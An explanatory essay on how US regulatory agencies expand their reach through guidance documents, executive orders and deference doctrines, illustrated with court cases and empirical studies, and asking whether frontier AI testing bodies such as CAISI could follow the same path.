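# How regulators extend their authority through guidance and delegated implementation, and whether frontier AI bodies could do the same

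## Where an agency's power comes from and what guidance is

Administrative agencies are the government bodies that carry out laws, such as environmental regulators, food and drug regulators and tax offices. A legislature passes a statute in fairly general terms, and an agency works out the detail, checks whether companies obey and penalises those that don't. In the United States, where much of the relevant law and scholarship comes from, an agency gets its powers from Congress. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it.

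Agencies often do more than any legislator clearly voted for. They publish guidance that companies follow even though they don't have to, take on duties that a president assigns by order, and continue practices that nobody challenges in court. There is an old argument in administrative law about whether this wrongly takes power from the legislature or is simply how government works. That argument now matters for the new public bodies that test and supervise frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist.

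### Statutes and their gaps

An agency's organic statute is the law that gives it power. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that Congress uses this statute to define the agency's field and can grant it powers to make rules, decide individual cases, investigate (with subpoenas and audits, for example) and enforce through fines or lawsuits. Granting these powers is called delegation, and the powers granted are the agency's statutory authority. Any action beyond that authority is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers".

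The boundary is often unclear, because Congress can't foresee every case. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example about electric motors. Congress authorised the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition didn't make clear how powerful a motor could be and still count as small. In 2010 the department settled on a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. Because Congress hadn't drawn a clear line, officials had to, and their choice would determine which manufacturers had to comply.

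Congress can leave an agency broad discretion. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its lawmaking power, but a statute satisfies the doctrine if it contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Courts have accepted principles as loose as an instruction to be generally fair and equitable. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

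### The ladder of documents

Governments act through documents of very different legal force. In the US federal system they run roughly as follows, strongest first.

| Document | Who makes it | By what procedure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Votes in both houses, then the president's signature or an override of a veto | Everyone it covers, agencies included |
| Legislative rule | An agency, using power from a statute | Public notice, comments, a final text with reasons | The people and companies it covers, and the agency |
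| Executive order | The president | Internal review and signature, usually publication | Executive-branch officials; outsiders only with support from the Constitution or a statute |
| Guidance | An agency | Largely the agency's choice | Formally nobody, though lawyers disagree about some of it |
| Informal request | Any official | None | Nobody |

Legislative rules have the force of law, but they are slow to make. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, invites anyone to comment, answers the comments, publishes a final version and then normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This process, called notice and comment, takes anywhere from several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules. An agency can skip steps for "good cause," as the Commerce Department did in October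 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

An executive order is quicker, but the president's power to issue one must also come from either the Constitution or a delegation from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Congress can also ratify an order afterwards by passing a statute or, in rare circumstances, by doing nothing. Orders can closely resemble legislation. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that defined a class of powerful AI models, imposed reporting duties on the companies developing them, and told the Commerce Department to write the detailed technical definition.

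Guidance comes in two forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). In an interpretive rule, an agency tells the public how it interprets a statute or regulation. In a general statement of policy, it announces how it plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. Either can take the form of a compliance guide, a staff training manual or a letter to a single company. Neither has to go through notice and comment, so an agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly. Lawyers widely agree that policy statements aren't binding, but there is less agreement about interpretive rules. Presidents have sometimes added safeguards, but a later president can revoke them. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to take public comment on significant guidance, and in 2021 President Biden revoked the order.

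Even so, companies do not necessarily feel free to ignore guidance. *Agency Guidance Through Interpretive Rules* (Emerson and Levin, 2019) discusses an official recommendation on keeping policy statements from becoming "binding as a practical matter", a condition usually called practical bindingness.

Informal requests have the least legal force. An official may ask a company for information, for a delay or for access to a product, and the company may refuse. An official document can also contain only a request. FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that the White House issued an executive order in June 2026 asking developers for early access to AI models.

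### Who decides what a vague statute means

When the motor manufacturers went to court, the judges had to decide how much weight to give the department's reading of the statute. Deference is a court's readiness to accept an agency's reading instead of deciding for itself. For forty years the governing case was *Chevron* (1984), a dispute over whether environmental regulators could let states treat a group of polluting devices as one "stationary source". Under *Chevron*, judges first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the exact question. If it had, they followed its answer. If the statute did not address it or was ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if they would have chosen a different one and even if the agency had recently changed its mind. The manufacturers lost in 2011 because the court found the definition ambiguous and the department's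 range reasonable.

It is unclear how much difference *Chevron* made. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by Barnett and Walker in which agencies won 77.4% of appeals-court decisions that applied *Chevron* deference and 53.6% of those that didn't. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the scholar Richard Pierce reviewed several such studies and concluded that the effect of doctrine was "barely detectable".

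In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, with the three liberal justices dissenting. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. Congress told courts in that act to decide "all relevant questions of law". In the majority's view, an unclear statute does not automatically let the agency decide what it means, and judges must find the best reading themselves. If the motor rule came up today, a court would probably compare the two definitions and pick the one more faithful to the statute.

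Courts still consider the agency's view. Under an older case, *Skidmore* (1944), judges give that view weight according to how carefully reasoned and consistent it is. The *Loper Bright* majority added that an agency's reading may be especially useful if it dates from around the time of the statute and has not changed since. Congress can also still delegate a decision openly, by telling an agency to define a term or to regulate where "appropriate". Courts then check only that the agency stayed within the delegation and gave sensible reasons.

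Courts apply a stricter test when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance. Under the major questions doctrine, the agency must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In 2023 the Supreme Court blocked the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans, finding that a power to "waive or modify" legal provisions in an emergency did not authorise it.

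In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan warned that courts would now play a commanding role in questions such as which rules will constrain AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this somewhat overstated, since Congress can still authorise an agency explicitly. This objection seems right for a carefully drafted future AI statute, but it doesn't much help an agency working from an old or vague one.

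The end of *Chevron* took away little that agencies relied on when they issued guidance, because courts had typically refused to give guidance *Chevron* deference. Much of the influence of guidance comes from disputes that never reach a judge, and the rules on who may sue help explain why so many don't.

### What a challenger needs

A company that believes a guidance document goes beyond the statute will normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It has to meet several requirements before a judge considers whether the company is right.

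A company suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) must challenge a final action by an agency. The president is not an agency under the act, so a company that objects to an executive order usually has to either wait for an agency to carry it out or bring a constitutional claim. Courts have also declined to review agencies' press releases and negotiating positions because they aren't "action" in the legal sense. *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the two-part test for finality. The agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences.

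Guidance tends to fail the second part, almost by definition. Two cases about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) show what makes guidance reviewable. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to review a document in which the EPA told its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. State permitting authorities could ignore the document, it did not require mining companies to do anything, and the EPA could not base an enforcement case on it. In 2000 the same court agreed to review EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution, despite a standard disclaimer that the guidance was not binding, because state authorities had to follow it when they wrote permits and companies needed those permits.

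The company also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of its own that it can trace to the agency and that a court could remedy. This is harder for other challengers to show, and a citizen who only believes that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority lacks standing. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning that the agency's decision has had, or will soon have, effects definite enough for a court to judge. A rule that forces companies to change their conduct or risk serious penalties is ripe immediately. Challenges to policy statements often have to wait. In 2003 the Supreme Court declined to decide one until it could see how the agency applied the policy. Finally, the default deadline for suing is six years after the challenger's injury.

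Under these conditions, the surest way for a company to get a court ruling on guidance is often to defy it, wait for the agency to enforce its view, and challenge that view then. A cautious company complies instead, so there is no enforcement case for a judge to rule on.

Agencies do not always escape review. The Congressional Research Service describes decisions in which judges looked at a document's practical effect, or treated an agency's findings as final because it was clear how the agency would act. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2014 that telling guidance from legislative rules was "quite difficult and confused", and a company deciding whether to sue can't be sure which line of cases a court will follow. As a last resort, a company can sue outside the Administrative Procedure Act by claiming directly that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. In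 2025, however, the Supreme Court confined such claims to cases where an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. That would be hard to show against a body that Congress has never legislated about.

Congress can overturn guidance more easily than the courts can. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel an agency's rule through a fast-track resolution, which the president must sign. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, treats even non-binding guidance as a rule for this purpose. Executive orders fall outside that act as well.

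### The bodies that test frontier AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It has no statute of its own and sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that issues voluntary standards and cannot make binding rules, investigate or enforce. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a research body that ministers set up inside a government department in 2023 without an act of Parliament. Of the three bodies, only the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act. Among other things, the Act lets the Commission decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

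Congress may establish CAISI in law. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its emphasis in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, and wants to write this one into law with $100 million a year for three years. A House committee approved the measure in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that in late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress convened in January. Under the draft that FedScoop described, CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary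 guidelines. It would have a legal footing and a budget, but little power to compel anyone.

People who study agencies see this kind of growth in broadly three ways. Some call it usurpation, because officials use documents that are hard to challenge to acquire a power they could not get from Congress. Others regard it as ordinary administration, because someone has to decide how a statute applies and companies would be worse off not knowing what agencies intend. Still others think long practice can make a power legitimate when legislatures, courts and the affected industries have tolerated it for decades, which lawyers call acquiescence. The dispute over frontier AI draws on all three views, though the bodies involved are only a few years old. Some people fear that requests for testing will become de facto licensing, with developers waiting for a government approval that no law requires.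 Others fear that bodies that can only ask will be too weak when a developer refuses.

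## The case that guidance lets agencies make law without authority

Critics who call this usurpation usually make two charges at once. The first is that the agency created a new duty without notice and comment, although it needed a legislative rule to do so. The second is that Congress never gave the agency power to create that duty by any procedure. An agency can fix the first problem by taking public comment and issuing the same policy as a rule, but fixing the second requires a new law from Congress.

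Companies and their allies make these charges most often, but an environmental group has made them too. In 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council brought both charges against the EPA because it thought the agency had used a guidance document to go easy on regions with too much ozone in the air. Judge Tatel (2011), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the EPA responded by "firing nearly all the arrows in its jurisdictional quiver", including an argument that the group lacked standing. The chemical industry's trade association sided with the EPA. Bloomberg Law's *Backlash Against ‘Guidance as Rulemaking’ Leads to Actions in Federal Court, Congress* called the decision a "stinging rebuke" to the agency, which lost on both charges.

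### From a vague statute to a settled practice

The same court had described the pattern eleven years earlier in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), an air-pollution monitoring case in which it agreed to review guidance despite a disclaimer. Judge Randolph called the phenomenon familiar and wrote, "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation." The facts of the case illustrate each step.

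The process starts with a broadly worded statute. In 1990 Congress required power plants and other fixed sources of pollution to hold state-issued operating permits. It told the EPA to set the minimum contents of a permit programme, including "monitoring and reporting requirements". In 1992 the EPA filled in some of the detail with a binding regulation. If an emission standard didn't already require periodic testing, the state had to add it to the permit.

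In September 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that was not formally binding, and the agency posted it on its website. Under it, states had to examine even the standards that already required periodic testing, and add more tests wherever the existing ones seemed too weak. The last paragraph was the disclaimer that the EPA had put on all its guidance since 1991. Apart from that paragraph, Randolph wrote, the document "reads like a ukase", an imperial Russian decree.

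Officials apply the guidance document as if it were law. The EPA could block a state permit by objecting within 45 days, and it admitted in court that its position on the disputed point was settled. Its field staff had to follow that position. Nearly every state complied, with Florida and Texas as possible exceptions.

Companies comply because they need something from the government, in this case a permit. State officials brought the guidance to permit negotiations and insisted on instruments that measure smoke continuously, even where the standard only required a trained observer to look at the plume.

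Later documents then build on the first. By April 1999 the EPA was drafting a much longer technical reference that expanded a six-point list for permit writers into a complex flow chart. A new permit writer using the flow chart would have had little reason to ask whether the 1992 rule supported it.

To decide whether a document is binding in practice, Randolph also looked at whether headquarters treats it as controlling in the field, whether the agency handles it like a legislative rule or bases enforcement on it, and whether companies and state officials believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. He reasoned that the agency's freedom to change its mind later makes no difference, since even the Constitution can change.

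The court set the guidance aside because the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule without going through rulemaking. The change was substantial. The companies said testing a single smokestack could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so moving from yearly to monthly tests would be expensive. Randolph also doubted that the EPA had the power to let state officials alter federal standards at all, but the court ruled on procedural grounds.

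The companies won, so courts can sometimes stop this process. But by the time of the ruling, states had been negotiating permits under the guidance for nineteen months. The challengers were also electric utilities and trade associations for the chemical and oil industries, and a smaller company may find it much harder to resist.

### A landowner against the Alaska Supplement

Richard Schok ran Flowline Alaska, a family business that makes and insulates pipe for the North Slope oil fields. It wanted to move to a 455-acre site in the town of North Pole, near Fairbanks. The work involved laying gravel, which is a pollutant under the Clean Water Act. Anyone who puts a pollutant like gravel into "the waters of the United States" needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps's regulations extended that phrase to wetlands next to other protected waters, so the company had to know how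 much of its land was wetland.

In 1987 the Corps issued a manual for identifying wetlands as guidance. To count as a wetland, land needed certain plants and soils, and enough water during the growing season. The Corps defined the growing season as the part of the year when soil 19.7 inches down is warmer than 5°C. The company argued that its permafrost never got that warm and so could not be wetland.

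In 1989 the Corps and other agencies switched to a new manual with looser criteria. Businesses and legislators complained, and Congress wrote into the budget act for 1993 that the Corps "will continue to use" the 1987 manual "until a final wetlands delineation manual is adopted". Congress also paid for a scientific study by the National Research Council, which in 1995 recommended either dropping the manual's approach to growing seasons or replacing it with regional criteria. The Corps responded with ten regional supplements covering the whole country.

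In its 2007 Alaska Supplement, the Corps preferred to identify the growing season by watching when plants turn green and grow. The government's lawyers, Francisco, Clark and colleagues, defended this as sensible science in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, arguing that soil temperature is a poor guide in a place with permafrost. Schok's lawyers came from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that sues agencies on behalf of property owners. They argued in *Complaint for Declaratory & Injunctive Relief* (2016) that only the relaxed standard allowed the Corps to regulate permafrost.

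The company had obtained a permit in 2004, but its customers postponed their own projects and the permit expired before it laid any gravel. It applied again in 2008. In 2010 the Corps decided that about 350 of the 455 acres were protected, including some 200 acres of permafrost. The company appealed within the agency, and in 2011 a review officer told it that soil temperature was "essentially irrelevant" to determining the growing season in Alaska. It objected to the permit that the Corps offered in 2012, lost, appealed again in 2014 and lost again in 2015. Another officer explained that the supplement took precedence wherever it conflicted with the manual. The Corps also justified following the supplement by citing its own earlier guidance, since the supplements in use in every other region had abandoned the old definition too.

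The company sued in 2016, lost in 2017, and lost on appeal in 2018. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, eleven years after the second application. *How agencies make law without making law* (Caruso, 2026), the foundation's own account, overstates what happened when it says the Corps put 200 acres "off-limits" and stopped the expansion. The Corps offered a permit to fill 118 acres of wetland, as much as the company had asked for. The dispute was over the conditions, which included turning the gravel pit into an 18-acre pond and leaving a buffer around it. The company's main losses were the years spent on appeals and 47 acres it could never build on.

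No court struck the supplement down, largely because the company relied on the sentence in the 1993 budget act. Courts presume that a provision in an annual budget act expires with the budget year unless Congress clearly makes it permanent, usually with a word such as "hereafter". The trial judge found the sentence ambiguous and, applying *Chevron*, accepted the Corps's view that it had lapsed. The judge added that the supplement refined the manual without contradicting it, and that the company's argument would also invalidate the nine other supplements. On appeal, two of the three judges agreed that the sentence had lapsed. The third, Judge Bea, thought it still bound the Corps, but he voted the same way because the manual itself allowed local methods.

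In the company's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), McCoy, Burling and colleagues pointed out to the Supreme Court that the Corps had described the 1987 manual as mandatory for years, and that the government had told another appeals court that Congress required it. The Corps first argued otherwise in this lawsuit.

Schok's case is therefore weak evidence that agencies use guidance to skip procedure. The company didn't make that claim, and Midpage's case summary, *Tin Cup, LLC v. U.S*, indicates that the Corps did take public comments on the supplement. The company also didn't ask the courts to decide whether the Clean Water Act itself covers permafrost. The case is better evidence that a lot can depend on a technical definition in a staff manual, and that it takes a long time to get a judge to review one.

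Alaska state legislators also asked for the supplement to be revoked in 2017, as Schiff's *Alaska legislators lodge support for permafrost case* (2017) reported, but it was still in force in May 2026. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading of the Clean Water Act in *Sackett v. EPA*. The Office of the Governor of Alaska's *SCOTUS Shrinks WOTUS* (2023) predicted that far fewer of the state's wetlands would need federal permits as a result. Jenner & Block's *After Sackett* (2026) puts the national effect at millions of acres.

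### How much guidance there is

One company's permit can't show how common the problem is. In *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026), the Pacific Legal Foundation tried to measure it. Its figures come from the online portals where President Trump's 2019 order had required agencies to list their guidance. The total rose from more than 73,000 documents in fall 2020 to more than 107,000 in summer 2022, a 46% increase, and has stayed roughly there since.

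This count doesn't show that agencies were writing guidance faster, because uploading a memo from 1990 raises the total just as uploading a new one does. A jump in the first two years, followed by a plateau, would be expected if agencies were working through a backlog. The total also includes plenty of routine material, and two of the foundation's staff concede in the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026) that many of the documents are "undoubtedly benign". The foundation is also not neutral, since it litigates against agencies and wants Congress and the president to restrict guidance. A statistical study, Raso's *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010), found that agencies do not often use guidance to avoid rulemaking.

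The foundation's examples are more useful than its count, although it chose them to support its case. In 2021 the Department of Education announced in guidance that the ban on sex discrimination in federally funded schools also covered sexual orientation and gender identity. A federal court later found that the department had exceeded its authority and skipped the required procedure. In another example, Caruso writes that the Federal Highway Administration used guidance to add equity requirements to a grant programme for electric-vehicle chargers, although the statute contained none.

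The two staff members call the general pattern "regulation by intimidation". A school that doubts the department's reading of the law could ignore the guidance, but it would risk an investigation and the loss of its federal funding. This is the critics' best argument, because an incorrect reading can last as long as no school takes that risk.

### Two documents that Congress never received

Critics also cite two findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked the GAO to examine two pieces of financial guidance from March 2013.

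In the first, three banking regulators set out their expectations for banks making leveraged loans, which are large loans to companies with a lot of debt relative to their cash flow. They warned, for instance, that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, taxes and similar items raised concerns in most industries. The GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the regulators should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. They had rarely done that with any guidance, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017).

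The GAO found only that the regulators had not sent Congress the report the act requires. It agreed with them that the guidance was not binding, but the act covers non-binding documents too. It did not find that the regulators should have taken public comment or that they had exceeded their powers.

They never sent it. In December 2025 two of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the guidance. In their joint statement (OCC, 2025), they blamed it for a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending, as business moved to lenders outside their supervision. They promised notice and comment for any replacement. The Federal Reserve had not yet withdrawn its version, and Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) called it an open question whether that version had any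 legal effect. The two regulators were justifying their own decision and gave no figures, but it is still striking that they attributed a market-wide shift to a nonbinding document.

The second document was a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans. Many buyers borrow through the dealer, and some lenders let the dealer raise the interest rate and earn money from the difference. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, and its definition of a creditor includes any company that takes over a loan and "participates in the decision" to grant it. The Bureau said that the lenders' standard practices probably amounted to participation, so lenders could be liable if dealers' mark-ups left minority buyers paying more.

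The Bureau told the GAO that the bulletin had no legal effect. *GAO to Toomey* (2017), from the Office of Senator Pat Toomey, countered that the Bureau had used it to impose millions of dollars in fines. Both could be true, because a fine would formally rest on the act, not the bulletin. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Bulletin on Indirect Auto Lending* (2017), the GAO reached the same conclusion as before, that the bulletin was non-binding but still a rule the Bureau should have sent to Congress.

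This time Congress passed a resolution under which the bulletin would have "no force or effect". The House took it up on 8 May 2018 (Congressional Record, 2018), and President Trump signed it that month. Such a resolution also bars an agency from later issuing a substantially similar rule, so the Bureau could not bring the policy back simply by holding notice and comment.

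## The case that guidance is ordinary and useful administration

When Congress cancelled the car-loan bulletin in 2018, it did not change the underlying statute. Lenders could still be liable for discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would still have to decide which lenders the statute covered. But lenders no longer had a published statement of the Bureau's view.

Defenders of guidance point out that legislators often choose vague words deliberately, either because they want specialists to settle technical points or because they can agree on a general aim but not on the details. Officials then have to interpret those words whenever they grant a permit or open an investigation. They can do this privately, one case at a time, or publish their interpretation first. Publishing seems fairer, since companies can plan around the interpretation and criticise it if they think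 it's wrong. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took this view in the early 1970s, and ACUS (2017) still cited its earlier advice that agencies should make policies affecting the public known "to the greatest extent feasible".

In an example Raso discusses, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had a binding rule that mine owners must report "diagnosed" cases of lung disease. Owners defined a diagnosis in widely different ways, so the agency published its own definition, which counted a case once a miner's X-ray crossed a particular disease level. A federal appeals court upheld this in 1993 as a clarification of the existing rule. Raso thinks the decision was reasonable but could imagine an equally convincing one against the agency, on the ground that the X-ray test made the safety standard stricter.

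Congress also sometimes requires agencies to issue guidance. A 1996 law directs agencies to explain regulations that affect small businesses, and since 2007 agencies have had to publish compliance guides for most new rules.

### What a full rulemaking costs

Putting every interpretation through notice and comment would be possible in principle but burdensome. Raso cites a count of 109 requirements that may apply to a rulemaking, and agencies frequently have to process thousands of comments and write long explanations. Political appointees stay for 18 to 24 months on average, so the person who starts a rule may not be there to finish it. And according to Richard Pierce, the scholar who doubted that *Chevron* made much difference, courts struck down more than half of challenged rules.

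Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) describes the Obama administration's attempt to clarify which waters and wetlands the Clean Water Act covers. Guidance from 2007 had left large grey areas. The administration first proposed new guidance, then withdrew it and went through a full rulemaking. The final rule came out in June 2015, more than six years into Obama's presidency, and a court blocked it before he left office.

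This expense might explain why agencies rely on guidance so much. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the scholar Todd Rakoff noticed a shift towards guidance in 2000, and others suspected the rising cost of rulemaking was partly responsible. This partly supports the critics, since an agency that chooses guidance because a rule would take years is avoiding rulemaking, even if its reasons are innocent.

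### Why companies follow guidance

Companies often want agencies to issue guidance and stick to it. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Parrillo that drug makers should be grateful to learn, before they spend $100 million on a planned study, that the agency won't accept it. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who later represented companies, said they complained far more often about reviewers ignoring guidance than about reviewers following it too closely. Eric Schaeffer, once the EPA's director of civil enforcement, said that "industry does not want discretion" and that it wants competitors to get the same treatment.

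Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes. About half worked in industry, a quarter were career officials, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. They worked across eight fields of regulation, and nearly half were experts on either the EPA or the FDA. He found them by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. This method is a sensible way to learn how an unfamiliar system works, but it can't show how often something happens. Of the 135, 93 were current or former agency officials, who may be inclined to think well of other officials' motives.

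He concluded that companies often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, as critics say, and that agencies are sometimes rigid about it. But he traced most of the pressure on companies to the statutes Congress wrote, and little of it to any plan by the officials who write guidance.

The pressure is strongest when a company needs approval in advance. It grows if the company can't survive without the approval, if the criteria are vague, if a second application would be expensive, or if the agency can take as long as it likes. A former senior EPA official compared two industries under the Clean Air Act. Carmakers can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead, so they do whatever the certifying office wants. Paper mills must renew their permits every five years, but they are much more willing to argue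 because, if they apply on time, the old permit stays valid until the new one arrives.

The same company can also behave differently after approval. An EPA official said that pesticide makers run whatever tests the guidance recommends while they are waiting for the agency to register a product. Most registrations are then permanent, and the EPA can cancel one only through a long proceeding. If the EPA asks for something more at that stage, the company can decline.

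Companies also follow guidance for reasons other than needing an agency's approval. A company that regulators inspect constantly will break some rule sooner or later, so it follows guidance to build up goodwill. Many large companies employ compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on getting along with the agency. Any company also has to consider its chances of being caught and how much a case would cost, even if the company won. These pressures vary widely among the firms that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau regulates. Banks generally read its guidance and usually act on it, but many of the 15,000 or more other lenders, debt collectors and similar firms "hope the agency will never find them", according to a former senior official there.

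These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the study. The agency is the same in each, and presumably its officials' intentions are too, yet companies respond very differently depending on what they need from it. But most of the comparisons rest on only one or two interviews. They also aren't entirely reassuring, because if the pressure comes from the statute, an official at a licensing agency can change an industry's conduct with a document that took little effort to issue, whether or not anyone meant to coerce the companies.

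### Whether agencies use guidance to evade rulemaking

Raso tested whether agency heads use guidance to escape scrutiny. If they do, the ratio of guidance to rules should rise near the end of a president's term, when Congress is hostile, or when agencies face many lawsuits. He studied the EPA, FDA, IRS, FCC and OSHA between 1996 and 2006.

The predictions failed. The ratio peaked in the third year of a presidency, at 11.4 guidance documents per rule, and was lowest in the eighth, at 2.3. It was higher when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress (9.4 versus 7.0), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Agencies that faced more congressional hearings or more appeals-court cases issued slightly less guidance relative to rules. This is fairly weak evidence, because only one president in the data, Clinton, reached a seventh and eighth year, and Congress may hold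 hearings because an agency has proposed a controversial rule.

Raso also used lists of significant guidance that President Bush had ordered agencies to make. "Significant" roughly meant that a document had an economic effect of $100 million a year or raised new policy questions. Raso counted 723 such documents in force in August 2008, compared with 9,338 significant rules that the same departments had issued since 1993. The comparison is a bit uneven because it includes only guidance still in force but all significant rules issued over fifteen years. Agencies also classified their own documents, subject to White House review. The count leaves out the FDA, which uses guidance heavily, the Commerce Department, and all independent agencies, including the Federal Reserve.

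Bush's appointees could easily have rewritten their predecessors' guidance, so Raso checked how much of it they changed. His table lists 103 revised documents. He gives the share as 11.8%, although 103 out of 723 is 14%. The Transportation Department revised 69 of them, mostly on technical points of aircraft safety. He took this as a sign that guidance rarely carries ideological policy. It could also mean that new officials are happy to keep powers they inherit. The small number of complaints is harder for critics to explain. In 2002, the White House invited the public to nominate guidance for reform. It received only 49 nominations, and four years later it had acted on 17.

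Newer figures don't repeat these tests. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a critical survey of federal regulation, cites a 2018 House committee report that found at least 13,000 guidance documents issued since 2008, at least 536 of them significant. That is about 4%, which fits Raso's account of many minor documents and a few important ones. Neither this count nor the Pacific Legal Foundation's larger one can show why an agency chose guidance over a rule.

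Both studies are also about procedure, so they don't address the critics' other charge, that Congress never gave the agency the power at all. An official who issues guidance in good faith and for lack of time can still misread the statute.

### A real chance to do something else

An agency can't easily change the statute that makes companies anxious to please it, but it can let a company depart from its guidance. In 1992, ACUS recommended that agencies give everyone they regulate a "fair opportunity" to ask for permission to do so. It revised this advice in *Agency Guidance Through Policy Statements* (2017), drawing on Parrillo's research. In 2019, it largely extended the revised advice to interpretive rules and suggested ways to let the public propose alternatives.

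Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility." When an agency allows a departure from its guidance, it should explain why in writing, make the explanation available to other officials and the public, and treat similar cases the same way from then on. The exceptions would gradually form a body of precedent. Many agencies try to do this, but he found several reasons why they often refuse departures instead.

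Agencies hesitate to grant exceptions to their guidance partly because competitors object. A company that spent money following the guidance will be angry if a rival gets permission not to, and journalists, campaigners and members of Congress may suspect a favour. A former senior EPA official said that staff might tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Officials who run Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, worried that one exception would lead many other hospitals and clinics to ask for the same.

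Exceptions also take a lot of work to justify. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes circulars that describe one acceptable way to meet a rule. An official at the airlines' trade association said that the described method "instantly" becomes the most attractive one, because an airline that wanted to use a different method would have to redo the agency's research and testing for it. Under principled flexibility, its competitors could then use the result for free. The agency also has to check the airline's evidence, and often needs a senior official to approve the decision.

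Busy offices have the least time to consider departures from guidance. The Army Corps of Engineers makes around 45,000 decisions a year on whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land, so it reduced its guidance to a checklist. When the Obama administration published more protective draft guidance, field staff kept using the old checklist. Elsewhere, companies hesitate to appeal to the manager of an official they will have to deal with again, and managers tend to back their subordinates. The FDA may tell a company that asks to run a different study that it can, but that the agency will decide whether the study is acceptable only after the company has paid for it.

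Sometimes officials refuse only because they are sure the guidance is right. Parrillo considers this the least defensible reason, since an agency that has made up its mind should write a rule. His remedy also does little for people harmed by lenient guidance, such as residents of the smoggy regions in the Natural Resources Defense Council's case. They are rarely present when an agency decides how strictly to treat a particular factory, so he suggests that agencies consult them when writing the guidance.

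### The 2019 order and what followed

In October 2019, President Trump issued an order that tried to impose safeguards on guidance across the executive branch. The administration reasoned that guidance could carry "the implicit threat of enforcement action" even with a disclaimer, as quoted by Federal News Network. Agencies had to list their guidance online and state that it lacked the force of law, according to AMWA, an association of water utilities. The Department of the Interior's *Procedures for Issuing Guidance Documents* (2021) adds that agencies had to let the public petition them to withdraw or change a document. Some agencies went further than the order required. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, promised at least 30 days of public comment on all its guidance and barred itself from using any document issued without it, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's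 *Agencies Rescind Their Regulations on Promoting the Rule of Law* (2021).

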